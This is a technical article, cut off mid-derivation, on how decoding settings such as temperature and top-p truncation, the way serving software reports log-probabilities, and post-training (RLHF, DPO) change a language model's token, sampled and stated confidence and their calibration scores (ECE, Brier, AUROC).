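# How decoding and sampling choices distort a language model's expressed uncertainty

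## Where a model's uncertainty can be read, and how it is scored

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and these probabilities provide a measure of uncertainty for each word it generates. A person using a chatbot doesn't see the probabilities, only the words produced from them by a procedure called decoding. After the model first learns to predict text, developers also give it post-training, which is further training on instructions, human preferences or tasks with checkable answers, to make it useful as an assistant. Decoding and post-training can each create a mismatch between how confident the model seems to a reader and how often it is right. Getting an honest confidence report therefore requires choosing which number to read and how to check it.

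### From raw scores to a whole answer

The unit of prediction is the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Common words usually have a token to themselves, while rare ones break into parts: in the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, "undoubtedly" stays whole and "bestest" splits. For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

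p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The softmax converts logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The next-token distribution is the same kind of list for the whole vocabulary.

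Decoding picks one token from this distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "all", so it gives the same text every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about a third of the time. Two common settings change the probabilities before the draw. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution, and nucleus sampling removes its least likely tokens. The decoder then adds the chosen token to the text, the network computes a new distribution, and the process repeats. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model might put most of its probability on "Charles" and then, once "Charles" is in the text, on "Darwin".

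Since each step takes the earlier steps as given, the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. None of these exceeds 1, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones whatever their content. The usual correction, given in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), is to take the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

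### One question, three readings

Take the question "What is the capital of France?" and a small model with the following (invented) odds. The first token is "Paris" with probability 0.55, "It" with 0.30 and "The" with 0.10, and everything else shares the remaining 0.05. After "It", the model gives 0.90 to "'s" and then 0.97 to "Paris", so the answer "It's Paris" has probability 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.97, or about 0.26. "The capital of France is Paris" comes to 0.09. (The token that ends an answer would add one more factor, which is left out here.)

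Token confidence is a score computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it can differ between two wordings of the same answer. If decoding produces "Paris", the score is 0.55. If it produces "It's Paris", the score is 0.26, or 0.64 after the length correction, which makes the longer wording score higher than the shorter one.

Sampled confidence is the share of repeated samples whose answers mean the same thing. The probabilities of the three wordings that name Paris add up to 0.90, so on average nine samples in ten will give that answer. Sampled confidence depends directly on decoding, because greedy decoding produces the same string every time and so gives 100% for every question, however hard.

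A model's uncertainty can also be read from its stated confidence, the number or hedge it writes, as in "Paris, 99% sure" or "I think it's Paris". The model generates the 99 in the same loop as the rest of the text, because it was a likely token at that point. No step in the loop copies the 0.55 or the 0.90 into the answer. Training may bring the written number into line with those probabilities, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee that they match.

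One answer can thus carry 0.55, 0.90 and 0.99 without any measurement error, because the three numbers measure different things. The token probability is the probability of a string after a particular text, so it depends on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) showed that the same answer scores differently after a bare question than after a prompt that also asks for a confidence. Sampling estimates the probability of a meaning under one decoding setting. The stated confidence is the model's claim about how likely its answer is to be correct.

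Gaps of this kind can be very large in real models. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five open models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question. The models got between 16% and 29% right, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence on the same questions. The exam was well beyond these small models, and the gap between stated and token confidence was smaller on four easier benchmarks. On those, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as the token probabilities, and sometimes better.

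### Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about the fact

Most of the probability missing from the 0.55 for "Paris" went to other ways of giving the same answer, so the figure overstates the model's doubt about the capital of France. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". A measure based on strings counts these as three different answers and gives a high uncertainty even when there is none about the fact. The paper instead groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are, and calls the result semantic entropy.

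*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) had earlier named the underlying problem. Valid wordings of an answer compete for a finite amount of probability, so each one reduces what is left for the others. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", the model gave the higher probability to "Canada", which is a worse answer but a much more common wording.

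*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) represents generation as a tree in which each branch adds a token and carries that token's probability. A string is one path through the tree, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along that path. A fact can be stated in many ways, such as "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh," so its probability is the sum over all the paths that state it. Herbold and Lemmerich argue that anyone who reports a model's uncertainty must first specify which strings count as the same outcome. They are right, because a string can have a low probability even when the fact it states has a high one.

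Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this trouble because each option is labeled with a letter, which is a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that their largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities over lettered options listed in the prompt. They would not have expected good calibration without the list, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability of one answer.

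A later comparison, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), supports this. It tested 23 open models on 1,000 exam questions in each of seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen letter matched accuracy best, followed by agreement among ten samples, verbal hedges (converted to probabilities using human ratings) and written percentages. When some of the models answered freely without options, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.54 for mean token probability and 0.49 for hedges. Terranova and colleagues' explanation is that token probabilities in free text reflect fluency. Hedges did only slightly better, and 0.49 is still a very large gap, so this is little reason to trust them. But a good result for token confidence on a multiple-choice exam is weak evidence that it will work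 on open questions.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

To score any of these signals, an evaluator needs a confidence between 0 and 1 and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. The table below lists ten answers, six of them right, each with three invented confidence scores. The inflated score is always at least 0.85, the constant score is always 0.60, and the graded score is either 0.80 or 0.40.

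| Answer | Verdict | Inflated | Constant | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | right | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 6 | right | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
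| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.345 | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.301 | 0.240 | 0.200 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.958 | 0.500 | 0.708 |

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that get 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the failure. The evaluator sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

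ECE = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |group accuracy − group confidence|

For the graded score, four of the five answers at 0.80 are right and two of the five at 0.40 are right, so both gaps between confidence and accuracy are zero, and so is the ECE. The constant score puts every answer in one group with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so its ECE is also zero. For the inflated score, all four answers at 0.95 are right (gap 0.05), two of the three at 0.90 are right (gap 0.233), and none of the three at 0.85 is right (gap 0.85). Weighting each gap by its group's share of the ten answers gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.233 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.345.

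The ECE is sensitive to the grouping. If the evaluator put all ten inflated scores into a single group, the ECE would fall to 0.305, the difference between an average confidence of 0.905 and an accuracy of 0.60. Earlier choices also affect it. When Karmakar and Chatterjee changed only how they normalised token probabilities over the answer options, ECE changed by 0.149 on average.

The Brier score, which does not require grouping answers, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.90, the squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong answer and 0.01 for a right one. For the inflated score, the ten squared differences sum to about 3.01, giving a Brier score of 0.301. This is worse than the 0.25 that results from saying 50% every time, a reference point Kadavath and colleagues mention.

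AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers. It is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half, and 0.5 is chance level. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The inflated score ranks the right answer higher in 22 of them and ties in two, so its AUROC is 23/24, or 0.958. The constant score ties in all 24, so its AUROC is 0.5.

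Under AUROC, the inflated score beats the constant score because it separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, while the constant score cannot separate them at all. ECE reverses the ranking because the constant score is perfectly calibrated and the inflated score is badly calibrated. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same constant 0.6 to argue that calibration alone cannot tell a user which answers to discard. The graded score does better under the Brier score, which is sensitive to both calibration and separation.

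The inflated scores are also easier to repair than the constant score. Relabelling the levels 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 as 1.00, 0.67 and 0 reduces ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.067, while leaving AUROC unchanged. This overstates the benefit, because the new labels come from the same ten answers. Relabelling does not help the constant score, which is the same for every answer. An adjustment after the fact may be enough when a signal ranks answers correctly but has the wrong scale. If the signal does not rank them at all, that information has to come from a different source, such as another signal or a change to the model.

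Models less often rank their right answers above their wrong ones reliably than they achieve good calibration. Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values for factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as the graded score's. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers.

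### What "honest" can mean

Kadavath and colleagues used "honesty" as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge. For confidence reports, two meanings of the term need separate names, because a model can satisfy either one and fail the other.

In one sense a report is honest if it matches accuracy. This is calibration, and checking it requires the right answers. In the other sense a report is honest if it matches the model's own internal odds. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave this a formal definition for text that may contain several assertions:

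faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to an assertion based only on its wording. Intrinsic confidence is the share of resampled answers (20 in the experiments) that do not contradict the assertion. An unhedged "Paris" from the model above has a decisiveness near 1 and an intrinsic confidence of 0.90, so its faithfulness is about 0.90. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) applies the same formula to each sentence and calls it "faithful calibration", in contrast to traditional calibration, which compares confidence with factual correctness.

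Suppose a model has learned a common mistake and names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 19 samples out of 20. If it writes "95% sure", its report is faithful but its answer is wrong. A model that makes enough of these errors is badly calibrated, even though every report reflects how often it gives that answer. Yona, Geva and Matias call such cases "honest mistakes" and hold that only more knowledge will remove them. A constant score has the opposite problem. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is calibrated, but the figure misreports its uncertainty both when its samples all agree and when they scatter.

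Faithfulness is the more modest target because the model already contains the information needed to reach it. Yona, Geva and Matias give this as their main reason for pursuing it. A model that assigns an answer a probability of 0.6 only has to express 0.6, whether or not the answer is true. But training shapes these internal probabilities. If post-training raises the probability of an answer from 0.6 to 0.95 without making such answers correct more often, a report of 95% misleads the reader even though it is faithful to the model.

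## What temperature and truncation do to the probabilities

Decoding, like post-training, can raise an answer's probability without making the answer right more often. Before drawing each token, a decoder usually applies a temperature to the next-token distribution and often truncates it by removing the least likely tokens. Both steps are simple arithmetic on the model's output that changes how sure the output looks without adding information about the question.

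### Temperature

Temperature T divides every logit before the softmax:

p_T(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Someone who has only the probabilities can still apply temperature. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same distribution as dividing the logits by T.

Take a question with four possible answers, each a single token, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Suppose these are well calibrated, so that over many questions with this profile the first answer is right 60% of the time, the second 25%, and so on. Setting T = 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.36, 0.0625, 0.01 and 0.0025. Dividing by their sum, 0.435, gives 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.01. Setting T = 2 takes square roots instead, and dividing by their sum gives 0.43, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.12.

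Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and ln 4, or 1.39 nats, when four answers are equally likely. The example has an entropy of 0.55 nats at T = 0.5, 1.03 at T = 1 and 1.28 at T = 2.

For a single choice like this one, the direction never varies. Writing β for 1/T, Mattei and Loureiro give the rate of change as

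dH/dβ = −β × (variance of the logits)

where the variance is taken under the tempered distribution. A variance cannot be negative, so entropy can only fall or stay level as β rises, which is to say as the temperature drops. They also state a stronger result that covers most other measures of spread. Raising the temperature never increases the probability of the top answer, nor the combined probability of the top two, the top three or any other number.

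The size of this effect by default depends on the software. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, checked the default temperatures in July 2026. The settings file for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, used 0.6, and llama.cpp, a program for running open models on ordinary computers, used 0.8. The OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces used 1.0, and Mistral's notes for its instruction-tuned models suggested 0.15. The answer to which the model assigns probability 0.60 would come up with probability 0.77 at temperature 0.6, 0.67 at 0.8, 0.60 at 1.0 and 0.997 at 0.15.

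Temperature can change which of two questions a model looks more certain about, even though it never changes which answer ranks first within a question. Suppose one question has two answers at 0.50 each, and another has a leading answer at 0.45 and eleven others at 0.05 each. At T = 1, the first question has the higher top probability. At T = 0.5, its top probability stays at 0.50 while the second question's rises to 0.88, because squaring the probabilities and renormalizing shrinks the share of the eleven smaller answers. Changing the temperature can therefore affect AUROC as well as calibration.

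### Truncation

Every truncation rule has the same form, which Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write with a set A of allowed tokens:

p_trunc(token i) = pᵢ / Σ_{j in A} pⱼ if i is in A, and 0 otherwise

The division hands the removed probability to the survivors in proportion to what they already had. The common rules differ only in how they choose A:

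- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction m of the largest, so pᵢ ≥ m × p_max.

After scaling at T = 0.5, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only the first two of the four answers, because the first has probability 0.83 and the second brings the total to 0.97. Rescaling changes their probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15, and entropy is now 0.42 nats, down from the original 1.03. The first answer is still right 60% of the time, so a user who reads 0.85 as its chance of being correct is overconfident by 25 percentage points. The Brier score for that answer worsens from 0.240 to 0.304.

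The same distortion affects repeated sampling. Two independent draws agree with probability 0.435 under the original distribution (the sum of the squared probabilities) and 0.75 under the adjusted one. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that, for any single next-token distribution, keeping only the most likely tokens makes two draws more likely to agree, and so does lowering the temperature, unless all the logits are equal. This affects any score based on agreement between samples, including semantic entropy.

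The probability that truncation removes was arguably never real uncertainty. The training loss grows without limit as the probability a model gives to the actual next token approaches zero. Hewitt and colleagues argue that models therefore place a little probability on every token, and they treat truncation as an attempt to undo this. High temperatures amplify these small probabilities. Suppose one token has probability 0.99 and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 100,000 others. At T = 1.5, the leading token falls to 0.32, and the other 0.68 goes to tokens that each had almost no probability before.

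But the common truncation rules also remove clearly plausible tokens. Top-p can drop a token with a probability of up to 1 − p if more likely tokens already cover p. In Hewitt and colleagues' example, a text begins with "Donald", and the large version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 as the next word. At p = 0.95, top-p removes every other continuation and raises the probability of "Trump" to 1.00. A confidence score computed after truncation would therefore omit the 4% that the model gave to other continuations, which is far too much to dismiss as hedging across a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

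Truncation is also harder to undo than temperature. If the temperature is known, raising the tempered probabilities to the power T and rescaling them recovers the originals exactly. After truncation, only the ratios between surviving tokens remain. In the four-answer example, the original ratio of 0.60 to 0.25 can still be recovered from the ratio of 0.85 to 0.15, but nothing in the truncated distribution shows that two other answers had a combined probability of 0.15. At p = 0.9, tokens at 0.91 and 0.999 both become 1.00, so the score can no longer distinguish doubtful cases from safe ones.

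### The order of the two steps

Dividing the logits by T doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, so top-k gives the same result whether it is applied before or after temperature. Top-p and min-p depend on the sizes of the probabilities, which temperature changes, so the order can affect their results. The table shows how many of the four answers remain under each order and the final probability of the first answer.

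| Setting | Temperature first | Truncation first |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5, top-k with k = 2 | 2 kept, 0.85 | 2 kept, 0.85 |
| T = 0.5, top-p with p = 0.9 | 2 kept, 0.85 | 3 kept, 0.83 |
| T = 0.5, min-p with m = 0.1 | 2 kept, 0.85 | 3 kept, 0.83 |
| T = 2, top-k with k = 2 | 2 kept, 0.61 | 2 kept, 0.61 |
| T = 2, top-p with p = 0.9 | 4 kept, 0.43 | 3 kept, 0.49 |
| T = 2, min-p with m = 0.1 | 4 kept, 0.43 | 3 kept, 0.49 |

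Applying min-p with a fraction m after temperature scaling keeps exactly the same tokens as applying it with m^T before scaling. A setting of 0.1 after T = 0.5 is therefore equivalent to a much stricter 0.32 on the original distribution, and after T = 2 to a more lenient 0.01.

These differences are small with four answers but can be very large with a full vocabulary. In the example where one token has probability 0.99 and 100,000 others share 0.01, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps one token if it runs before temperature scaling and about 85,000 if it runs after scaling at T = 1.5. Min-p with m = 0.1 keeps one token in either order.

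Some software applies temperature before truncation, and some applies it after. According to La Rosa, llama.cpp truncates first by default, while the paper's main experiments apply temperature first. Swapping the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points on seven models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. At a temperature of 1.0, scaling has no effect and the two orders are equivalent, so some of that difference may be sampling noise. Reports of sampled confidence should still include the order along with the settings, because the same temperature and truncation values can produce different distributions depending on which step comes first.

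Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, propose a truncation rule that keeps the same tokens whether it is applied before or after temperature. It sorts the logits, measures the gap between each one and the next, and divides that gap by the full range of the logits and by its position in the list. It then cuts the list at the gap with the largest result. Changing the temperature scales the gaps and the range equally, so the cut stays in place. This keeps unlikely tokens out at high temperature, but the resulting probabilities can still misrepresent the model's uncertainty. If the four answers are the whole vocabulary, the cut falls after the first answer, which then gets a probability of 1.00 at every temperature.

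### Temperature applied one token at a time

So far each answer has been a single token. Most answers are longer, and a decoder applies temperature separately at every step. Applying it to whole answers would require raising the probability of each complete text to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of those values over all possible texts. There are far too many texts to compute that sum.

The shortcut of applying temperature token by token can move an answer's probability in the opposite direction from applying it to whole answers. Suppose a model gives a complete one-token answer with probability 0.40 and otherwise starts with "The", followed by one of six equally likely endings. Each longer answer then has probability 0.10. At T = 0.5, applying temperature to whole answers would raise the short answer's probability to 0.73, because it is four times as likely as any other answer. Applying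 it token by token lowers that probability to 0.31, because "The" is the more likely first token, at 0.60.

Mattei and Loureiro show that raising the temperature does not always increase the spread of a model's output distribution. Their toy model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.51 if the first is 1, and 0.01 if the first is 0. The entropies recomputed from these probabilities are as follows, in nats, rounded to three places.

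| T | Probability that the first token is 1 | Entropy of the first token | Entropy added by the second | Entropy of the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.693 | 0.381 | 1.074 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.692 | 0.361 | 1.053 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.688 | 0.378 | 1.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.674 | 0.403 | 1.077 |
| 0.05 | 0.690 | 0.619 | 0.427 | 1.046 |

Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the two-token text less predictable. The paper's prose swaps the two branches when it explains this, but the chain rule for entropy makes the direction clear:

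H(sequence) = H(first) + P(first = 1) × H(second, after 1) + P(first = 0) × H(second, after 0)

A lower temperature reduces each of the three entropies on the right, as it must for single choices. It also makes the first token more likely to be 1, which leads to the coin flip. Between T = 1 and T = 0.5, the total falls mainly because the small uncertainty remaining after a 0 disappears. Between 0.5 and 0.1, the total rises because the shift toward the coin flip outweighs the slight sharpening of the individual choices. Below 0.1, the sharpening outweighs the shift, and the total falls to zero as T approaches zero.

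The rise is only 0.024 nats, in a model that Mattei and Loureiro built to produce it, and they leave open how much the effect matters in real language models. But it is enough to show that the temperature setting is not a reliable measure of how much a model's answers vary, so that variation has to be measured from the samples themselves.

Srivastava finds a different gap between single tokens and whole texts. Srivastava computed the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, at T = 0.1 for 200 fixed passages from four books. Two draws for the same passage matched 90% of the time on average. Two draws from the average of all 200 distributions would match only about 2% of the time, because different passages call for different words. Varied wording across a text therefore doesn't show that the model was unsure at any point in it.

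### Which probabilities the software returns

Software that exposes token probabilities usually returns their natural logarithms, called log-probabilities. The 0.60 answer has a log-probability of −0.51. After temperature scaling at T = 0.5 and top-p truncation at p = 0.9, its probability is 0.85 and its log-probability is −0.16. A request with those settings could return either number under the same label, "logprobs".

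The current version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, returns raw log-probabilities by default, according to its guide. It computes these before applying temperature, penalties or truncation. The `--logprobs-mode` setting can switch the output to processed log-probabilities, which reflect all of those steps, or to raw or processed logits. The guide lists the raw default as a change from the previous version of the engine, so confidence scores from before and after an upgrade may not be comparable.

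The raw value is the better choice for a confidence report. In the four-answer example, an answer with a raw probability of 0.60 is right 60% of the time and one with 0.25 is right 25% of the time, whichever of the two the sampler picks. The processed values of 0.85 and 0.15 are too high for the first answer and too low for the second as estimates of correctness, but they are accurate estimates of how often this decoder will produce each answer. Sampled confidence measures that frequency, and no logging option can convert it back to the raw scale. A user who compares raw token confidence with sampled confidence under these settings would find a 25-point gap for the first answer that comes entirely from the decoder.

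When an answer has several tokens, its raw probabilities still depend on the sampling settings in one way. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* that the temperature affects which tokens enter the text. Each later distribution is conditional on those tokens, so two runs at different temperatures can give different raw probabilities because they contain different words.

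Moslonka and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's interface also typically returns values from the raw logits, whatever temperature the user sets, and that it returns them for at most 20 tokens per position. At T = 1, those 20 tokens hold most of the probability. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) measured the share held by the 20 most likely tokens in 12 language models and found between 95% and 99.7%, while the single most likely token held only 57% to 65%. A user can also estimate the effect of a lower temperature from the 20 raw values, since the missing tokens would hold even less of the probability. This doesn't work for high temperatures. In the earlier example, the 100,000 unlikely tokens hold 1% of the probability at T = 1 and 68% at T = 1.5.

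Where documentation is missing or out of date, a user can test whether log-probabilities are raw or include temperature, provided the interface returns them and accepts a change of temperature. The user sends the same prompt at T = 1 and T = 0.5 and compares the two leading candidates for the first token only, because the texts may differ after that. If the values are raw, the difference between the two log-probabilities stays the same, apart from small numerical noise. If they include temperature, the difference doubles at T = 0.5, from 0.88 to 1.75 in the four-answer example. To test for truncation, the user adds a strict top-p setting and checks whether any candidates vanish or drop to zero probability. The test works on OpenAI's interface, Google's Gemini interface and a local server, and it is worth repeating for each new model.

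### What hosted models still let users change

Anthropic's Claude interface has moved toward fixed sampling settings. According to the company's 2025 migration guide, a request to Claude Sonnet 4.5 can set temperature or top-p, but setting both causes an error. The developer reference that Anthropic published by April 2026 states that models released after Claude Opus 4.6 accept no temperature other than 1.0 and no top-p below 0.99, and that they reject any top-k setting. The reference lists no option for requesting log-probabilities.

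The October 2026 entry for Claude Haiku 5.5 in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warns that code written for the model's predecessor can fail if it sends temperature, top-p or top-k. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted non-default values for these settings in November, so what a user can control depends on the model as well as the company.

Under these limits, users of the newer Claude models can measure sampled and stated confidence but not token confidence. They can also no longer inflate agreement between samples by lowering the temperature, which removes one source of distortion. However, nobody outside the company can test how much temperature affects a confidence score.

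An intermediary can hide such a limit. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A request at T = 0.2 then succeeds, but the temperature setting has no effect on sampling. An evaluator who compared several temperatures this way would find that sampled confidence barely changed, and could mistake this for evidence that the model's confidence is stable.

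## Finding out what post-training has done to the probabilities

The decoder doesn't distort a raw log-probability at T = 1, but post-training has already changed the model that produces it. The four-answer example assumed that an answer with probability 0.60 is right 60% of the time. Whether that holds for a real model depends on how its developers trained it. In 2023, OpenAI published the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training, for GPT-4. On part of MMLU, an exam with four options per question, the ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074. OpenAI treated post-training as a single step, so the comparison doesn't show which part of it worsened calibration. It also doesn't explain why the model was so well calibrated before post-training.

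### Why base models tend to be calibrated

A base model learns by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. For each token of the training text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to one of two possible continuations in many similar passages, but that continuation follows in only 60% of them. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.70 − 0.4 ln 0.30, or 0.696. A probability of 0.60 would reduce the loss to 0.673, the minimum. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives the general result that minimizing cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero only when they match.

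That explains why single tokens are calibrated, including the letters of a multiple-choice exam. It is less obvious why open answers should be, because the loss is defined without reference to meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. It sorts outputs into classes by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and takes the probability of the largest class as the model's confidence on a question. Sampled confidence at T = 1 estimates this probability.

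Their central theorem states that this confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of one simple kind would lower the model's loss. The adjustment takes all questions on which the model has the same confidence c, multiplies the probability of every string in the largest class by the same factor e^τ, and rescales. If the largest class is right on a share a of those questions, the average loss changes by

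ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

The logarithm comes from the rescaling, which affects every question, and the term a·τ comes from the questions where the right answer is in the largest class. The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a. If confidence exceeds accuracy, the slope is positive and a slightly negative τ lowers the loss. If the two are equal, the slope is zero and no value of τ helps, because the curve is convex. For c = 0.70 and a = 0.60, the best τ is −0.44. It lowers the confidence to 0.60 and reduces the loss by 0.023, the same saving as in the two-way choice above.

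The theorem doesn't show that real models reach this point. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, and they have only partial proofs of this. The assumption is plausible, partly because developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Nakkiran and colleagues also argue that the adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers would be distributed. A model that writes one token at a time has to start shifting probability away from "Paris" answers at the first token, before it has settled on a wording, but it doesn't need to know the right answer to do this.

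Three predictions follow. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training with reinforcement learning or preference data can break this calibration, because it replaces the cross-entropy loss with a different objective. Reasoning before answering can also break it, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation from the question alone.

### What happened on real models

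To test the predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets, two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For every question they drew 50 samples at T = 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the samples with whether its answer was correct. The prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics, a chain of thought.

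Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. For single tokens, by contrast, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that larger base models were better calibrated, both on multiple-choice exams and on names in Wikipedia text.

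Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The most informative comparison is between the base model Mistral-7B and two models derived from it. The first had supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example responses with the usual cross-entropy loss. The second also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. The theory predicts this, since only DPO abandons cross-entropy. However, the comparison covers only one lineage, and the DPO model had also had the most training.

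The base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were underconfident instead. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions to a problem give the answer 18 and the other 20 give various other numbers. The model's confidence in 18 is 0.60, but the most common answer to problems like this was almost always right. The same models were calibrated on these mathematics problems when they answered immediately.

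Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their explanation directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. The models were well calibrated where the add-on succeeded and poorly calibrated where it failed, which was with chains of thought and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The test doesn't require the correct answers, so researchers could in principle use it to identify a poorly calibrated base model before grading any responses.

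The explanation applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect even a base model to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia has the same problem.

### How a reward changes the odds

In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). Training then adjusts the language model to earn a high average score without moving too far from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage. Writing π for the new probabilities and π_ref for the reference probabilities, the objective is to maximize

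Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference, and β sets the price of moving away from it. To find the optimum, define a distribution

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

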